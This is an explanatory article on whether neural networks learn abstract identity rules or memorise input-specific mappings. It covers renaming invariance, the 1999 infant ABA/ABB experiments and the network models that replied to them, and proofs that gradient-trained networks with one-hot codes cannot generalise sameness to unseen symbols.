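# How neural networks learn abstract rules, and how this differs from memorising specific inputs

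## What makes a rule abstract

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It may learn an abstract rule, which gives an answer based on how the symbols in an input relate to each other, regardless of which symbols they are. A symbol is any discrete item in an input, such as a letter, syllable, variable name or word. The network may instead learn an input-specific mapping, a set of associations between particular inputs and their answers that implies nothing about other inputs. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether networks learn abstract rules at all. The answer matters most when a network is given an input unlike the ones it learned from.

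In *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) imagine telling people that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones. Most people will immediately say that YY is good and YZ is bad, although neither Y nor Z appeared in the list. Many learning programs would not make this distinction. A program that has only learned which particular words are good or bad has no basis for judging YY and YZ differently.

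### How a network takes in a word

A network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) describes the usual arrangement as an input layer, an output layer, and one or more hidden layers between them. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Training means showing the network examples with known answers, comparing its output with those answers, and changing every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the weights contain whatever the network has learned.

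A neural network takes numbers as input, so letters must be encoded as numbers. The simplest scheme is one-hot encoding, which represents each letter as a list of 26 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 whose position identifies the letter. A two-letter word is two of these lists end to end, or 52 numbers. No two letters have their 1 in the same position, so their encodings have no overlap. A distributed encoding instead gives each letter several nonzero numbers, so two letters can share some of the same nonzero positions.

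A language model's symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table holds an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts, for each token. To produce output, the model uses an unembedding table to score each possible token. Most language models are transformers, which are built around attention. For each position in the text, the model computes a query, a key and a value from the embedding. How well one position's query matches another's key determines how much of the other's value the first position receives.

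Only the two tables distinguish one token from another. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proves a lemma to this effect. If one permutes the vocabulary, replacing the tokens in a text and reordering the rows of both tables to match, a transformer assigns the new text the same probability as the original. A model in use, however, keeps its trained tables fixed, so the probability may change when only the tokens are replaced. When Y takes the place of A, the model uses Y's own embedding, however much or little training has shaped it.

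### Renaming

Renaming gives the idea of an abstract rule an exact form. To rename is to replace each replaceable symbol with another, consistently, so that equal symbols stay equal and different ones stay different. In mathematical terms a renaming is a one-to-one function π from the vocabulary onto itself, applied symbol by symbol to an input x. Where the answers come from a fixed set of labels, such as good and bad, a rule f is abstract if for every input and every renaming

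f(π(x)) = f(x).

If π maps A to Y and G to Z, then AA becomes YY and AG becomes YZ. For the rule to be abstract, the verdict must be the same for YY as for AA, and the same for YZ as for AG.

Sometimes the answer is itself a symbol. A copying rule returns A when the input is A, so when the input becomes Y the answer has to become Y as well. The condition is then

f(π(x)) = π(f(x)),

or in words, the answer to the renamed input is the renamed answer. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, prove that a modified transformer of their own design meets this condition whatever its training. Their motivating cases come from logic and programming, where the functions "take x and return x + 1" and "take y and return y + 1" are the same function under two names.

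A rule can mention particular symbols and still be abstract over the rest. Işık and Li split the vocabulary into interchangeable tokens and tokens with fixed identities, and only the interchangeable ones can be renamed. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with tiny computer programs. One pattern reads "α=1; β=-1; print(α)" and has the label +1; the other ends in "print(β)" and has the label −1. Any variable name can replace the Greek letters, but "print" and the numerals are fixed. Such a pattern is a template. In a second version, the variables hold symbols instead of numbers and the right answer is the printed symbol, so the second condition applies.

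When a task also relies on memorised facts, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) allows only renamings that preserve those facts. Two tokens must belong together exactly when their replacements do. Suppose the 26 letters form 13 fixed pairs, A with B, C with D and so on. If A becomes C, B must become D. About 5 × 10^13 of the roughly 4 × 10^26 possible renamings preserve the pairs. A rule is therefore always abstract relative to some set of renamings, and it is worth asking which set the researchers had in mind in any given experiment.

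The definition has older roots in geometry and logic. In the nineteenth century, Felix Klein classified geometries by the transformations of space that leave their notions unchanged. Fewer notions qualify as more transformations are allowed. *What are Logical Notions?* (Tarski, 1986), based on a 1966 lecture, allows every one-to-one transformation of the whole domain onto itself and defines logical notions as those invariant under all of them. A relation is invariant under a transformation if it holds between x and y exactly when it holds between what x and y are mapped to.

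Only four rules for two-letter words are unaffected by renaming the letters. Renaming can turn any word whose letters match into any other matching word, and any mismatched word into any other mismatched word. An abstract rule must therefore treat all 26 matching words alike and all 650 mismatched words alike. The four rules are that every word is good, no word is good, only matching words are good, and only mismatched words are good. Without the renaming condition, there are 2^676 ways to sort the words into good and bad.

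Three-item sequences allow more. Two patterns that recur in this field are ABA and ABB, which need nothing beyond a test for equality:

- x₁x₂x₃ follows ABA if x₁ = x₃ and x₁ ≠ x₂
- x₁x₂x₃ follows ABB if x₂ = x₃ and x₁ ≠ x₂

No particular symbol appears in either definition. The sequences "ga na ga" and "li ti li" both follow ABA, and psychologists have played sequences like these to seven-month-old infants.

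### Functions and steps

Renaming is a condition on what a system does, while two other accounts bear more on what it must be like inside. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Relations between Variables* (2001), a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, looks for functions that nobody could get right on new inputs by memory alone, and settles on universally quantified one-to-one mappings. "Universally quantified" means that the function holds for everything in its domain, such as every integer or every verb stem. "One-to-one" means that each output belongs to a single input. Copying, f(x) = x, is the standard example. Two others are the English progressive, which adds "-ing" to any stem, even a newly invented one, and the Indonesian plural that turns *buku* (book) into *buku-buku*.

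The one-to-one requirement ensures that every new input has its own new output, so no stored answer can be correct. When a function has only two outputs, a stored answer can be correct for a new input. Marcus leaves such cases open, including the function that returns 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, because it is harder to be sure what mechanism produced the answer. Classifying two-letter words as good or bad is another such case. His caution seems right, since a guess between two labels is correct half the time, while a guess at an unfamiliar word almost never is.

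Marcus's class and the renaming condition therefore do not cover exactly the same rules. Copying satisfies both. The same-different task, deciding whether two items are identical, satisfies the renaming condition but is many-to-one, so it falls outside Marcus's class. Doubling a number is universally quantified and one-to-one, but it fails the renaming condition because it depends on the numbers' values. If 3 and 4 swap names, doubling the renamed 3 gives 8, while renaming the double of 3 gives 6.

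The philosopher Nicholas Shea classifies the steps inside a system, not the functions it computes. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021), he calls a step content-specific if it leads to correct results only because of the particular things represented at its input and output. For example, a network that labels photographs has learned to go from certain shapes to "train" and from others to "cherry". Each step works because those shapes usually do come from trains or cherries, and how to treat trains correctly is no guide to how to treat cherries. By contrast, the inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is non-content-specific, because the same step still works with meerkats and skittishness in place of sparrows and flying. Shea proposes to understand the old contrast between associations and rules as this distinction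 between content-specific and non-content-specific steps.

Shea's later book, *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), sharpens the definition. Whether a step is correct always depends on the meaning of some terms, because a step that is correct for "all" can be incorrect for "some". What he now calls a content-general step is one whose correctness depends at most on broadly logical terms like "all", "and" or "if". He allows that steps can be more or less content-general. Arithmetic is towards the general end because it applies to quantities of anything, but it still requires that the things represented are quantities. Doubling, which is awkward for the renaming condition, can be treated here as an intermediate case.

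Marcus draws conclusions about mechanism only when each input has its own output. Shea does not require this, so by his standard a network that really compares two letters and then outputs "good" or "bad" performs a non-content-specific step. Marcus also ties rules to variables, and holds that a system must distinguish a variable from its current value. Shea sees variables as only one way to perform such a step, since the inference about Abe uses an actual name and actual properties. Marcus finds no rule in a look-up table that pairs 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve, 3 with Cain and 4 with Abel. Shea's definition gives the same result, since each line of the table is right only because of what that line contains.

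Millière goes further than Shea on the matter of degree, arguing that nothing in the design of modern networks sharply separates the two styles of computation and that transformers come to perform both.

### Why a closed vocabulary cannot settle the question

A complete table for two-letter words needs 26 × 26 = 676 entries, while the rule needs one comparison. A 27th letter would add 53 entries to the table but leave the rule unchanged, and a table of all pairs from a 50,000-word vocabulary would have 2.5 billion entries. The rule's smaller size does not guarantee that a network will learn it, because the table and the rule both fit the same training words.

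In the experiments of Brugiapaglia and colleagues, the training set held 72 words, with 24 matching words from AA to XX and 48 mismatched ones. The other 604 possible words were unlabelled, and all 2^604 ways of labelling them agree with the training data. Only one of these is abstract in the sense of the renaming condition, and the training data give no reason to prefer it. Marcus gives a smaller example. People see 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself as the output, and then have to give the output for 1111. They answer 1111, but every training output ended in 0, so 1110 fits the evidence just as well.

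Perfect behaviour can come from memorised answers. A table with all 676 entries filled in correctly satisfies f(π(x)) = f(x) for every renaming of the 26 letters, since the definition concerns only which answer goes with which input. If a table and a comparison agree on every possible input, they are the same function. Even a list of just the 26 good words, with everything else counted as bad, gives a perfect score without comparing the two letters to each other.

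Measures of consistency share this limit. To compute a score called alpha-covariance, Işık and Li give a model n renamed versions of one problem, undo the renaming in each answer and count the number of different answers, u. The score is 1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1), so five versions that produce two different answers score 0.75, and full agreement scores 1. A low score is good evidence that a model depends on particular names, but a high score on familiar names is weaker evidence of a rule, because a complete table would also score high, as would a model that is wrong in the same way every time.

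There are two ways to tell whether a network has learned a rule or memorised a table of answers. One is to look inside the network and find out which computation produces its answers. Marcus points out that a network with several units per variable can implement copying with one uniform set of connections or hold an arbitrary mapping, depending entirely on its weights. The other is to test the network on symbols that were absent from its training, since the rule still gives an answer for them but a table has no entry. Boix-Adserà and colleagues take this second approach, scoring models on variable names that never occurred in the training data, because that data is easy to memorise.

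### Four grades of novelty

However, an input can be "new" in several ways. Frank (2006) links how systematic a network is to how large a gap it can handle between training and test sentences, and draws on a distinction between test words that keep their grammatical positions from training and those that appear in new ones. For abstract rules, it helps to separate four grades of newness.

| What is new | Two-letter example |
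|---|---|
| A combination of familiar symbols | Training has G and L in both positions; the test is GL, which training left out |
| The position or role of a familiar symbol | Training has Y only in first position; the test is YY |
| A symbol that shares features with familiar ones | Y never occurs, but its code overlaps with those of other letters |
| A symbol with no trained features | Y never occurs, and its code overlaps with no other |

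New combinations are the easiest test. The list of 26 good words is enough to classify every mismatched word correctly, because any word not on the list counts as bad. This can make accuracy misleadingly high. Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested on 52 words, consisting of YY, ZZ, YZ, ZY and the 48 words that put one of the other 24 letters before a Y or a Z. A list running from AA to XX would be enough to get all of them right except YY and ZZ. The informative comparison is whether YY and ZZ receive higher ratings than YZ and ZY.

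Handling a familiar symbol in a new role can be hard for a network. Marcus trained a network to predict the next word of a sentence, using examples such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily". People complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", but the network failed to do so, even when he first trained it on sentences like "the bee sniffs the blicket" so that the word was no longer new. The difficulty depends on the network's design. The 52-number scheme for two-letter words has a separate input unit for Y in second place. If Y has only come first in training, that unit is as untrained as one for an unknown letter. A transformer, by contrast, looks up the same embedding for Y in every position.

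The effect of encoding is clearest when new symbols have familiar features. Along with one-hot codes, Brugiapaglia and colleagues tried a distributed code in which each letter has three active places out of 26, so that on average three letters use any given place. Networks trained on A to X had therefore already been trained on many of the places that make up Y. On average, they rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, though far from perfectly. This pattern did not appear with one-hot codes or with a third kind of code, in which every letter is a dense list of numbers and all the lists are at right angles to one another. Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, had already run the task with one-hot and distributed codes. They drew new random codes for each run and averaged over many runs, so that no single lucky code could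 decide the outcome.

The partial success probably reflects something short of the full rule. A network can learn, feature by feature, that the same features should be active in both halves of a word. This carries over to a new letter to the extent that the letter consists of familiar features, so it is not yet a rule for any letter. It is still useful, and much human generalisation may work the same way.

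Only a wholly unseen symbol tests for that. Under one-hot encoding, the unit for Y is 0 throughout training. Marcus explains that the standard training method changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The weights leading out of Y's unit therefore stay at their random starting values. The equivalent in a language model is a token whose embedding has had no useful training or, as Işık and Li note, a token added after training, which has no row in the embedding table. If the task is to output the new symbol, not just classify it, the network also needs a way to give that symbol a high score.

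These grades matter because training data never cover every input a network will receive. A network that relies on input-specific mappings can do very well on inputs from the training distribution, the source of its training examples. Outside that distribution, performance depends on the kind of novelty. If two experimenters train similar networks on the same rule, but one withholds combinations of letters and the other withholds individual letters, they can report opposite findings and both be right. The choice of encoding can also lead to opposite findings. In the word YY, Y is a wholly unseen symbol for a network with one-hot inputs, but a partly familiar one for a network with three active places per letter.

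## Infants, early networks and the ABA and ABB patterns

In 1999 Marcus, Vijayan, Bandi Rao and Vishton tested whether seven-month-old infants could carry a pattern over to new syllables. The 16 infants in their first experiment listened to about two minutes of synthesised speech. One group heard 16 ABA sequences, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", three times each in random order. The other group heard ABB sequences of the same eight syllables, such as "ga ti ti". The test then used four sequences of new syllables: "wo fe wo" and "de ko de", which follow ABA, and "wo fe fe" and "de ko ko", which follow ABB.

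Infants cannot say what they have learned, so the experimenters timed how long they looked toward the source of a sound. Each infant sat on the lap of a parent, who wore headphones playing classical music. A light flashed on one side, and a loudspeaker behind it repeated a test sequence until the infant had looked away for two seconds or 15 seconds had passed. Infants who had learned the pattern should find a sequence that broke it more interesting and look longer. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer during the unfamiliar pattern. The average looking time was 9.0 seconds for the unfamiliar pattern and 6.3 seconds for the familiar one.

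The new syllables ruled out one simple explanation. Infants can learn how often one syllable follows another, but "wo" had never followed or preceded anything, so such statistics were zero for both patterns. All the sequences also had three syllables, so counting could not help. Two further experiments, each with 16 infants, dealt with subtler explanations:

- In the first experiment, "wo fe wo" and some of the training sequences shared an order of voiced and unvoiced consonants (the vocal cords vibrate for "d" but not for "t"). Infants might have learned that order. In the second experiment every training syllable began with a voiced consonant, while the test syllables, "ba", "po", "ko" and "ga", differed in voicing. Fifteen of 16 infants again looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern, for 7.35 seconds against 5.6.
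- ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not, so infants might have noticed only that. The third experiment compared ABB with AAB, which both contain one. All 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern, for 8.5 seconds against 6.4.

An infant could have passed all three experiments by comparing only the last two syllables, which match in ABB and differ in both ABA and AAB. This comparison is still an abstract rule, but it covers less than the full pattern. *Relations between Variables* reports pilot data showing that infants can also tell AAB from BAB, which this comparison cannot distinguish because the last two syllables differ in both.

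The finding is not entirely secure. Alhama and Zuidema, in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, mention similar experiments that found no effect, and another study in which infants looked longer at the familiar pattern. The test syllables were also new only in the sense that they had not appeared earlier in the experiment. After seven months of hearing speech, the infants had probably heard most of their sounds, so "wo" was closer to a symbol with familiar features than to a completely new one.

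### Copying binary numbers

Marcus had already argued that the usual networks would fail at this kind of task. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he trained a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units to copy ten-digit binary numbers. When he trained it on all 1,024 numbers, it learned to copy them all. When he trained it only on the even ones, which end in 0, it got the last digit of odd numbers wrong. Given ten 1s, it produced nine 1s and a 0. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples did not help. People copy the final 1 as well, as in the earlier four-digit example.

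The reason lies in back-propagation, the standard training method. After each example, it changes the weight from a hidden unit a to an output unit j by

change = η × δⱼ × (activity of a), where δⱼ = (tⱼ − yⱼ) × yⱼ × (1 − yⱼ).

Here η is the learning rate, tⱼ is the correct output and yⱼ is the actual output, between 0 and 1. For the last digit of an even number, tⱼ is always 0, so δⱼ is always negative. If the output is 0.5, δⱼ is −0.125. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from a hidden unit at 0.8 then falls by 0.01. Such decreases continue until the last output unit stays near 0 for every training input. The formula for the tenth digit does not include the correct values of the other nine, so what their output units learn about copying does not carry over to it.

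The last input unit, like the unit for the unseen letter Y in a one-hot code, still has its outgoing weights at their random starting values. When an odd number switches this unit on, it sends an arbitrary signal to the hidden layer. The last output unit has learned only to stay off, so it remains off for odd numbers too.

A network can fail to apply a function to a digit even if it has already learned to use that digit in another task. Marcus taught a network to copy both odd and even numbers, then trained it to reverse strings of digits using only even numbers. It still failed to reverse the odd ones. People who see that WXH becomes HXW and HKX becomes XKH can easily turn SOC into COS, although S, O and C were not in the examples. The network needs training on the particular function with each symbol in the relevant position.

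The argument does not cover every network. If a single input unit holds the whole number and a weight of 1 connects it to a single output unit, the network will copy any number. Marcus regards this as a built-in copying operation, and so as an implementation of a rule rather than an alternative to one. Several replies to the infant study faced the same objection.

### The simple recurrent network

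The leading network model of language learning at the time was the simple recurrent network, which the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990. It receives a sequence one item at a time and learns to predict the next item. After each step, it copies the activities of its hidden units into a set of context units. At the next step, the hidden units receive both the new item and the contents of the context units:

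hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁).

In this formula, xₜ is the current item, hₜ is the hidden activity, W and U are tables of weights, and f is a fixed function. When "ti" follows "ga", the hidden activity depends on both syllables. A network trained on ABA patterns should then predict "ga", and one trained on ABB patterns should predict "ti".

Marcus trained this network on the infants' sequences and found that it could not complete the new ones. If each syllable has its own unit, the network fails for the same reason as with the tenth digit. "Wo" was never the correct answer during training, so every training step pushed its output unit towards 0. More examples of the same kind don't help. By Marcus's argument, a network trained on "an X is an X" with 999 words would still fail on the thousandth word.

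When syllables are coded by their phonetic features, new syllables share some features with the training syllables. But in the infants' second experiment, all the training syllables were voiced, so the network learned always to predict a voiced syllable. To complete "ba po" as an ABB sequence, it would have to predict the unvoiced "po". *Relations between Variables* reports that switching to phonetic features had no effect on the result.

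### Replies from network modellers

The psychologists James McClelland and David Plaut accepted that a network can generalise only to items that activate some of the same units as its training items. But they argued that this overlap can arise in the hidden layers even if it is absent from the input, because earlier learning can lead the network to recode quite different inputs in similar ways. They suggested that infants' hearing might recode sounds similarly. If it registers loudness relative to neighbouring sounds, then "very loud, loud, loud" and "medium, soft, soft" both become "louder, softer, softer". It might also register whether a sound repeats the previous one. AAB would then become "same, different" and ABB "different, same", which ordinary statistical learning could distinguish.

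The suggestion about repetition would explain the infants' behaviour, but it still involves an abstract step, because a mechanism that detects sameness between any two sounds has to compare them regardless of which sounds they are. McClelland and Plaut could fairly answer that Marcus's account needs the same mechanism, in which case both sides have to explain where it comes from.

Mark Seidenberg and Elman tried to show that a network can learn the ABA and ABB patterns. They trained a simple recurrent network on 120 syllables to signal whether each one repeated the last, then trained it to answer 0 for ABA and 1 for ABB. It gave 0.004 and 0.008 for the new sequences "ba po ba" and "ko ga ko", and 0.853 and 0.622 for "ba po po" and "ko ga ga". *Relations between Variables* objects that the training signal came from an outside teacher that applied a rule (output 1 if x = y, otherwise 0). This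 objection seems too strong, because a teacher can use a rule without the network acquiring it, and the test examines the network. A better objection, which Alhama and Zuidema also discuss, is that the network received feedback and examples of both patterns, while the infants received no feedback and heard only one pattern before the test.

Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes used a network with no training on sameness. It had separate units for the test syllables and an extra hidden layer. After training, they froze the connections between the two hidden layers and let the other connections keep learning during the test. The network learned new sequences faster when they followed the familiar pattern, and Marcus saw the same effect in pilot runs.

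He then tested whether the network had learned the ABA pattern or something simpler. Once the ABA-trained network had learned to treat "wo fe wo" like "ga ti ga", he gave it "fe wo wo" and "fe wo fe". It favoured "fe wo wo", apparently because it had learned that "wo" comes last. When Marcus and Bandi Rao ran a matching experiment with infants, the infants looked longer at "fe wo wo", as expected if they had learned ABA and found the ABB sequence unfamiliar. This is the most informative comparison in the early debate, because the network favoured the sequence that the infants seemed to find unfamiliar.

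Other modellers changed how the syllables were encoded. Michiro Negishi represented vowel height and place of articulation as continuous numbers. Thomas Shultz gave each syllable a single number, with one unit for each of the three positions, and trained a network to reproduce its input. Both models made larger errors on the unfamiliar pattern, and the modellers took these errors to correspond to the infants' longer looking. *Relations between Variables* argues that a unit of this kind is already a placeholder, because its connections treat every number it holds in the same way.

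Marius Vilcu and Robert Hadley, whose analysis Alhama and Zuidema describe, found that Shultz's trained network was not simply copying syllables across. They also found that its success was specific to the original stimuli. It could not tell ABA from ABB with other phonemes, and it failed on syllables whose numbers lay outside the training range. A rule about sameness would have worked in both cases.

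Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin had a network predict the boundaries between syllables, and it did better on sequences with the unfamiliar pattern. *Relations between Variables* points out that they reported no statistical test of this main result. Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus reproduced the infants' result only after adding a component that compared each syllable with stored ones. Several networks in these early replies reproduced the infants' looking times, but none was convincingly shown to have learned the pattern from the infants' examples alone.

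### Pre-wiring and pre-training

Infants come to an experiment with a developed brain and months of experience, while most of these networks started from random weights. In *Pre-Wiring and Pre-Training*, Alhama and Zuidema (2018) tested how much each advantage contributes. They first repeated the original simulation with a simple recurrent network, using 160 combinations of settings for each pattern and running each combination 16 times to match the 16 infants. They checked whether the known syllable closest to the network's prediction was correct more often for the familiar pattern.

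On the test sequences used with the infants, the network showed a significant difference in the right direction under none of the settings after ABA training and under 1.88% of them after ABB training, so its failure was not due to an unlucky choice of settings. The results were rather different on a larger test of 25 triplets with additional new syllables.

For comparison they used an echo state network, in which the connections among the hidden units are random and fixed, and training changes only the weights to the output. The fixed part retains traces of recent inputs for a while. The pre-wired version adds a delay line, a chain of groups of units in which each group passes a copy of its contents to the next. This keeps the earlier syllables available in a stable form, but the network still has to learn which group to use. The table gives the percentage of settings with a significant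 difference on the larger test.

| Network | Training pattern | Better on familiar pattern | Better on unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | ABA | 1.88% | 1.25% |
| Simple recurrent | ABB | 39.38% | 0% |
| Echo state | ABA | 1.50% | 21.50% |
| Echo state | ABB | 60.50% | 0% |
| Echo state with delay line | ABA | 11.33% | 5.67% |
| Echo state with delay line | ABB | 57.50% | 0.17% |

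ABB is easier for all three networks, probably because the syllable to repeat has just arrived. For ABA, the network has to retain the first syllable while the second comes in. The delay line helps with this, but not much. Even with the best settings, the pre-wired network rarely predicted the correct syllable more than 12% of the time for ABA or 20% for ABB.

Pre-training made the larger difference, but only when the network also had the delay line. The procedure starts with four syllables for the A position and four for the B position. After each round of training, it replaces one syllable in each set with a new one and continues from the weights already learned. Over 100 rounds, the accuracy of the network with the delay line rose from very low to high on both patterns. Without the delay line, the same pre-training left accuracy close to 0 for ABA and mostly around 20% for ABB. Alhama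 and Zuidema conclude that a network needs both pre-training and the delay line.

The result is an advance on the earlier models because the network had to produce the right syllable, not just a label. But the pre-training used the same pattern as the test, so the network had already been trained on ABA or ABB with roughly a hundred syllables in each position. Infants are unlikely to have had such practice. Alhama and Zuidema leave open whether introducing new syllables gradually would still work if the pre-training followed an unrelated grammar. They attribute the gain to this gradual introduction, but they did not train a network on the same syllables all at once, so greater data diversity (here, more different syllables) could explain much of it.

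### A preference or a correct answer

The pre-wired network without pre-training could show a significant difference between the patterns even though most of its predictions were wrong. If infants also predicted poorly but distinguished the patterns, the 1999 experiments would have had the same results. A difference in looking time shows that infants detected something that separates the patterns, but not that an infant who hears "wo fe" expects "wo". Alhama and Zuidema therefore think the debate overestimated infants as well as underestimating networks.

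Marcus had judged infants by their preferences and his own network by whether it predicted the right syllable. Researchers who replied to him mostly used weaker measures, such as the size of the error, the speed of a response or the number of presentations needed. The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. When Altmann and Dienes measured the distance between their network's output and the correct output, the network matched the infants. Marcus replied that the network wavers between the two patterns if its most active output unit is taken as its answer.

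The stricter standard is the right test of whether a network has learned an abstract rule, because a habit such as expecting "wo" at the end can produce a preference without an abstract rule. Adults meet this standard in the copying task, since they give the whole number correctly. The infant data can support only a comparison of preferences. Alhama and Zuidema recommend reporting both measures for every model, and know of no experimental procedure that would reveal exactly what the infants learned.

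## Proofs that some networks cannot extend a rule to new symbols

Marcus supported his argument about new symbols with simulations, which leave open whether another network or setting would give a different result. In *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, Tupper and Shahriari also objected that phrases such as "outside the training space" had no formal definition, so it was unclear exactly which learners the argument covered. They replaced these phrases with a condition on symmetry. In *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021) later proved that many networks trained in the usual way meet this condition.

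### The invariance theorem

A learning algorithm here takes a set D of rated words and one more word w, and returns a rating L(D, w). This covers both training the network on D and then applying it to w. Let τ be a transformation that turns each word into a word, and let τ(D) be the training data with every word transformed and every rating left alone. The theorem has two conditions:

1. τ(D) = D. The transformation leaves the training data as they were.
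2. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). Transforming the training data and the test word together leaves the rating as it was.

The conclusion is that L(D, τ(w)) = L(D, w), so the trained learner rates a word and its transformed version alike. The proof takes two steps:

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)), by condition 1, because D and τ(D) are the same data

L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), by condition 2.

Suppose that τ reverses each word and that the training words are AA, BB and CC, which reversal leaves unchanged. The data then favour neither order, so a learner with no built-in preference for either position must rate AB and BA alike.

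For sameness, the useful transformation swaps Y and Z in second position only:

τ(xY) = xZ, τ(xZ) = xY, and τ leaves every other word alone.

If no training word contains Y or Z, the swap leaves the training data unchanged, but it turns YY into YZ. Any learner that meets condition 2 must therefore give YY and YZ the same rating, although one is good and the other bad. Making the same swap in first position shows that YY and ZY must also get the same rating, so all four words made of Y and Z are rated the same.

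This τ is not a renaming, because renaming Y as Z changes both positions and turns YY into ZZ, which is still a good word. There are 26! renamings of the alphabet, but 26! × 26! ways to shuffle the letters separately in each position. A learner that has all of these shuffles as symmetries cannot learn sameness, because it treats the Y in first place and the Y in second place as unrelated symbols.

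Condition 1 requires only that Y and Z never come second, so the training data may include YA or ZB. The theorem therefore covers familiar symbols in new positions as well as unseen ones.

Networks start from random weights, so two runs on the same data give different ratings. Tupper and Shahriari therefore compared averages, and proved that YY and YZ have the same average rating. Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove the stronger result that the two ratings have the same distribution. For example, if 30% of trained networks rate YY above 0.5, then 30% rate YZ above 0.5. A single network may well rate YY higher, but their proof implies that a network is just as likely to rate YZ higher.

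### Why gradient descent meets the second condition

A fully connected network first multiplies its input by a table of weights, C. If B stands for all the other weights, the rating is f(B, Cw). The transformation is also multiplication by a table, T. With one-hot codes, T swaps the last two of the 52 input numbers, which stand for Y and Z in second place. Since

C(Tw) = (CT)w,

a network with weights C treats the transformed word exactly as a network with weights CT treats the original word. CT is just C with its last two columns swapped.

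Now imagine two networks, one trained on D with weights C and the other trained on τ(D) with weights C′. The proof follows them through training:

1. At the start, the weights are independent random numbers from the same bell curve. Swapping two columns makes no difference to how likely a table is, so C′T has the same distribution as C.
2. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (the standard method, which uses a small batch of examples at a time) subtracts the step size θ times the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. By the chain rule, the second network's gradient is G(C′T)Tᵀ, where G is the gradient formula for the original data and Tᵀ is T with rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying the whole update by T gives

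   new C′T = old C′T − θ G(old C′T) TᵀT.

If T is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves all lengths and angles, TᵀT cancels out and C′T follows the same update rule as C. C′T therefore still has the same distribution as C at the end of training, so the second network's rating of τ(w), f(B′, C′Tw), has the same distribution as f(B, Cw).

The weights show why. The hidden layer receives column 25 of C plus column 51 for YY, and column 25 plus column 52 for YZ. No training word activates input 51 or 52, so columns 51 and 52 keep their random starting values. Nothing connects column 51 to column 25, even though both stand for Y.

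### Which encodings and penalties the proof covers

The result depends on T, which in turn depends on how the letters are encoded. T is orthogonal both for one-hot codes, where it swaps two entries, and for random orthogonal codes (dense lists of numbers at right angles to one another), where it is a reflection.

Designers often add a penalty on large weights to the training objective, and the transformation T must leave this penalty unchanged too. Any orthogonal T preserves the sum of squared weights. A penalty on the sum of absolute values is unchanged only if T rearranges the entries or flips their signs, so the proofs don't apply to the random orthogonal codes when this penalty is used. The same restriction on T applies to the popular training method Adam, because it scales the step for each weight separately. The table shows which cases the proofs of Brugiapaglia and colleagues cover.

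| Training | One-hot | Random orthogonal | Overlapping codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, no penalty or squared penalty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adam, no penalty or squared penalty | Yes | No | No |
| Exact minimum, absolute-value penalty | Yes | No | No |
| Exact minimum, no penalty | Yes | Yes | Only if the codes are linearly independent |

The last two rows assume that the training objective has a single best set of weights, which is rarely true of a neural network. A "No" means only that the proof does not apply.

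The proof does not apply to overlapping codes, because an orthogonal transformation preserves the overlap between any two codes. Suppose Y shares two active places with A, and Z shares none. A transformation that leaves A unchanged and turns Y into Z would have to change an overlap of two into zero, so it cannot be orthogonal. The training data can then affect Y and Z differently.

Even with overlapping codes, a network does not learn sameness for every possible input. The codes of the 24 training letters span at most 24 dimensions. If each code has 26 or more numbers, we can choose two vectors α and β of equal length that are at right angles to each other and to all the training codes. The theorem then applies to a swap of α and β, so a network trained by gradient descent rates the pair (α, α) like the pair (α, β). These vectors probably encode no actual letter, and one can object that they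 are not fair test items, but they show that the network's success depends on familiar features.

### The three-encoding experiment

Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested these predictions on the letter task already described, with its three encodings and its 24 matching and 48 mismatched training words. Their networks had one, two or three hidden layers of 256 units. They trained each design 40 times per encoding, with new training words and new random codes each time. Each run used 5,000 rounds of stochastic gradient descent.

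The networks with two or three hidden layers learned the training words almost perfectly, while those with one layer did less well. The networks partly succeeded on the new words only with the overlapping codes. With the other two encodings, networks of every depth failed to tell YY and ZZ from YZ and ZY. The hidden units used a function with a kink, which the proof does not strictly cover, so the failure seems to extend a little beyond the proven cases.

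As described, the experiment drew its 48 mismatched words from the whole alphabet. About seven of them would then contain a Y or a Z, so the swap would slightly change the data. Tupper and Shahriari had avoided this by using only letters from A to X. Their one-hot networks rated YY and ZZ at around 0.3 and the mismatched test words at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and increasing the layer size to as many as 1,024 units made little difference.

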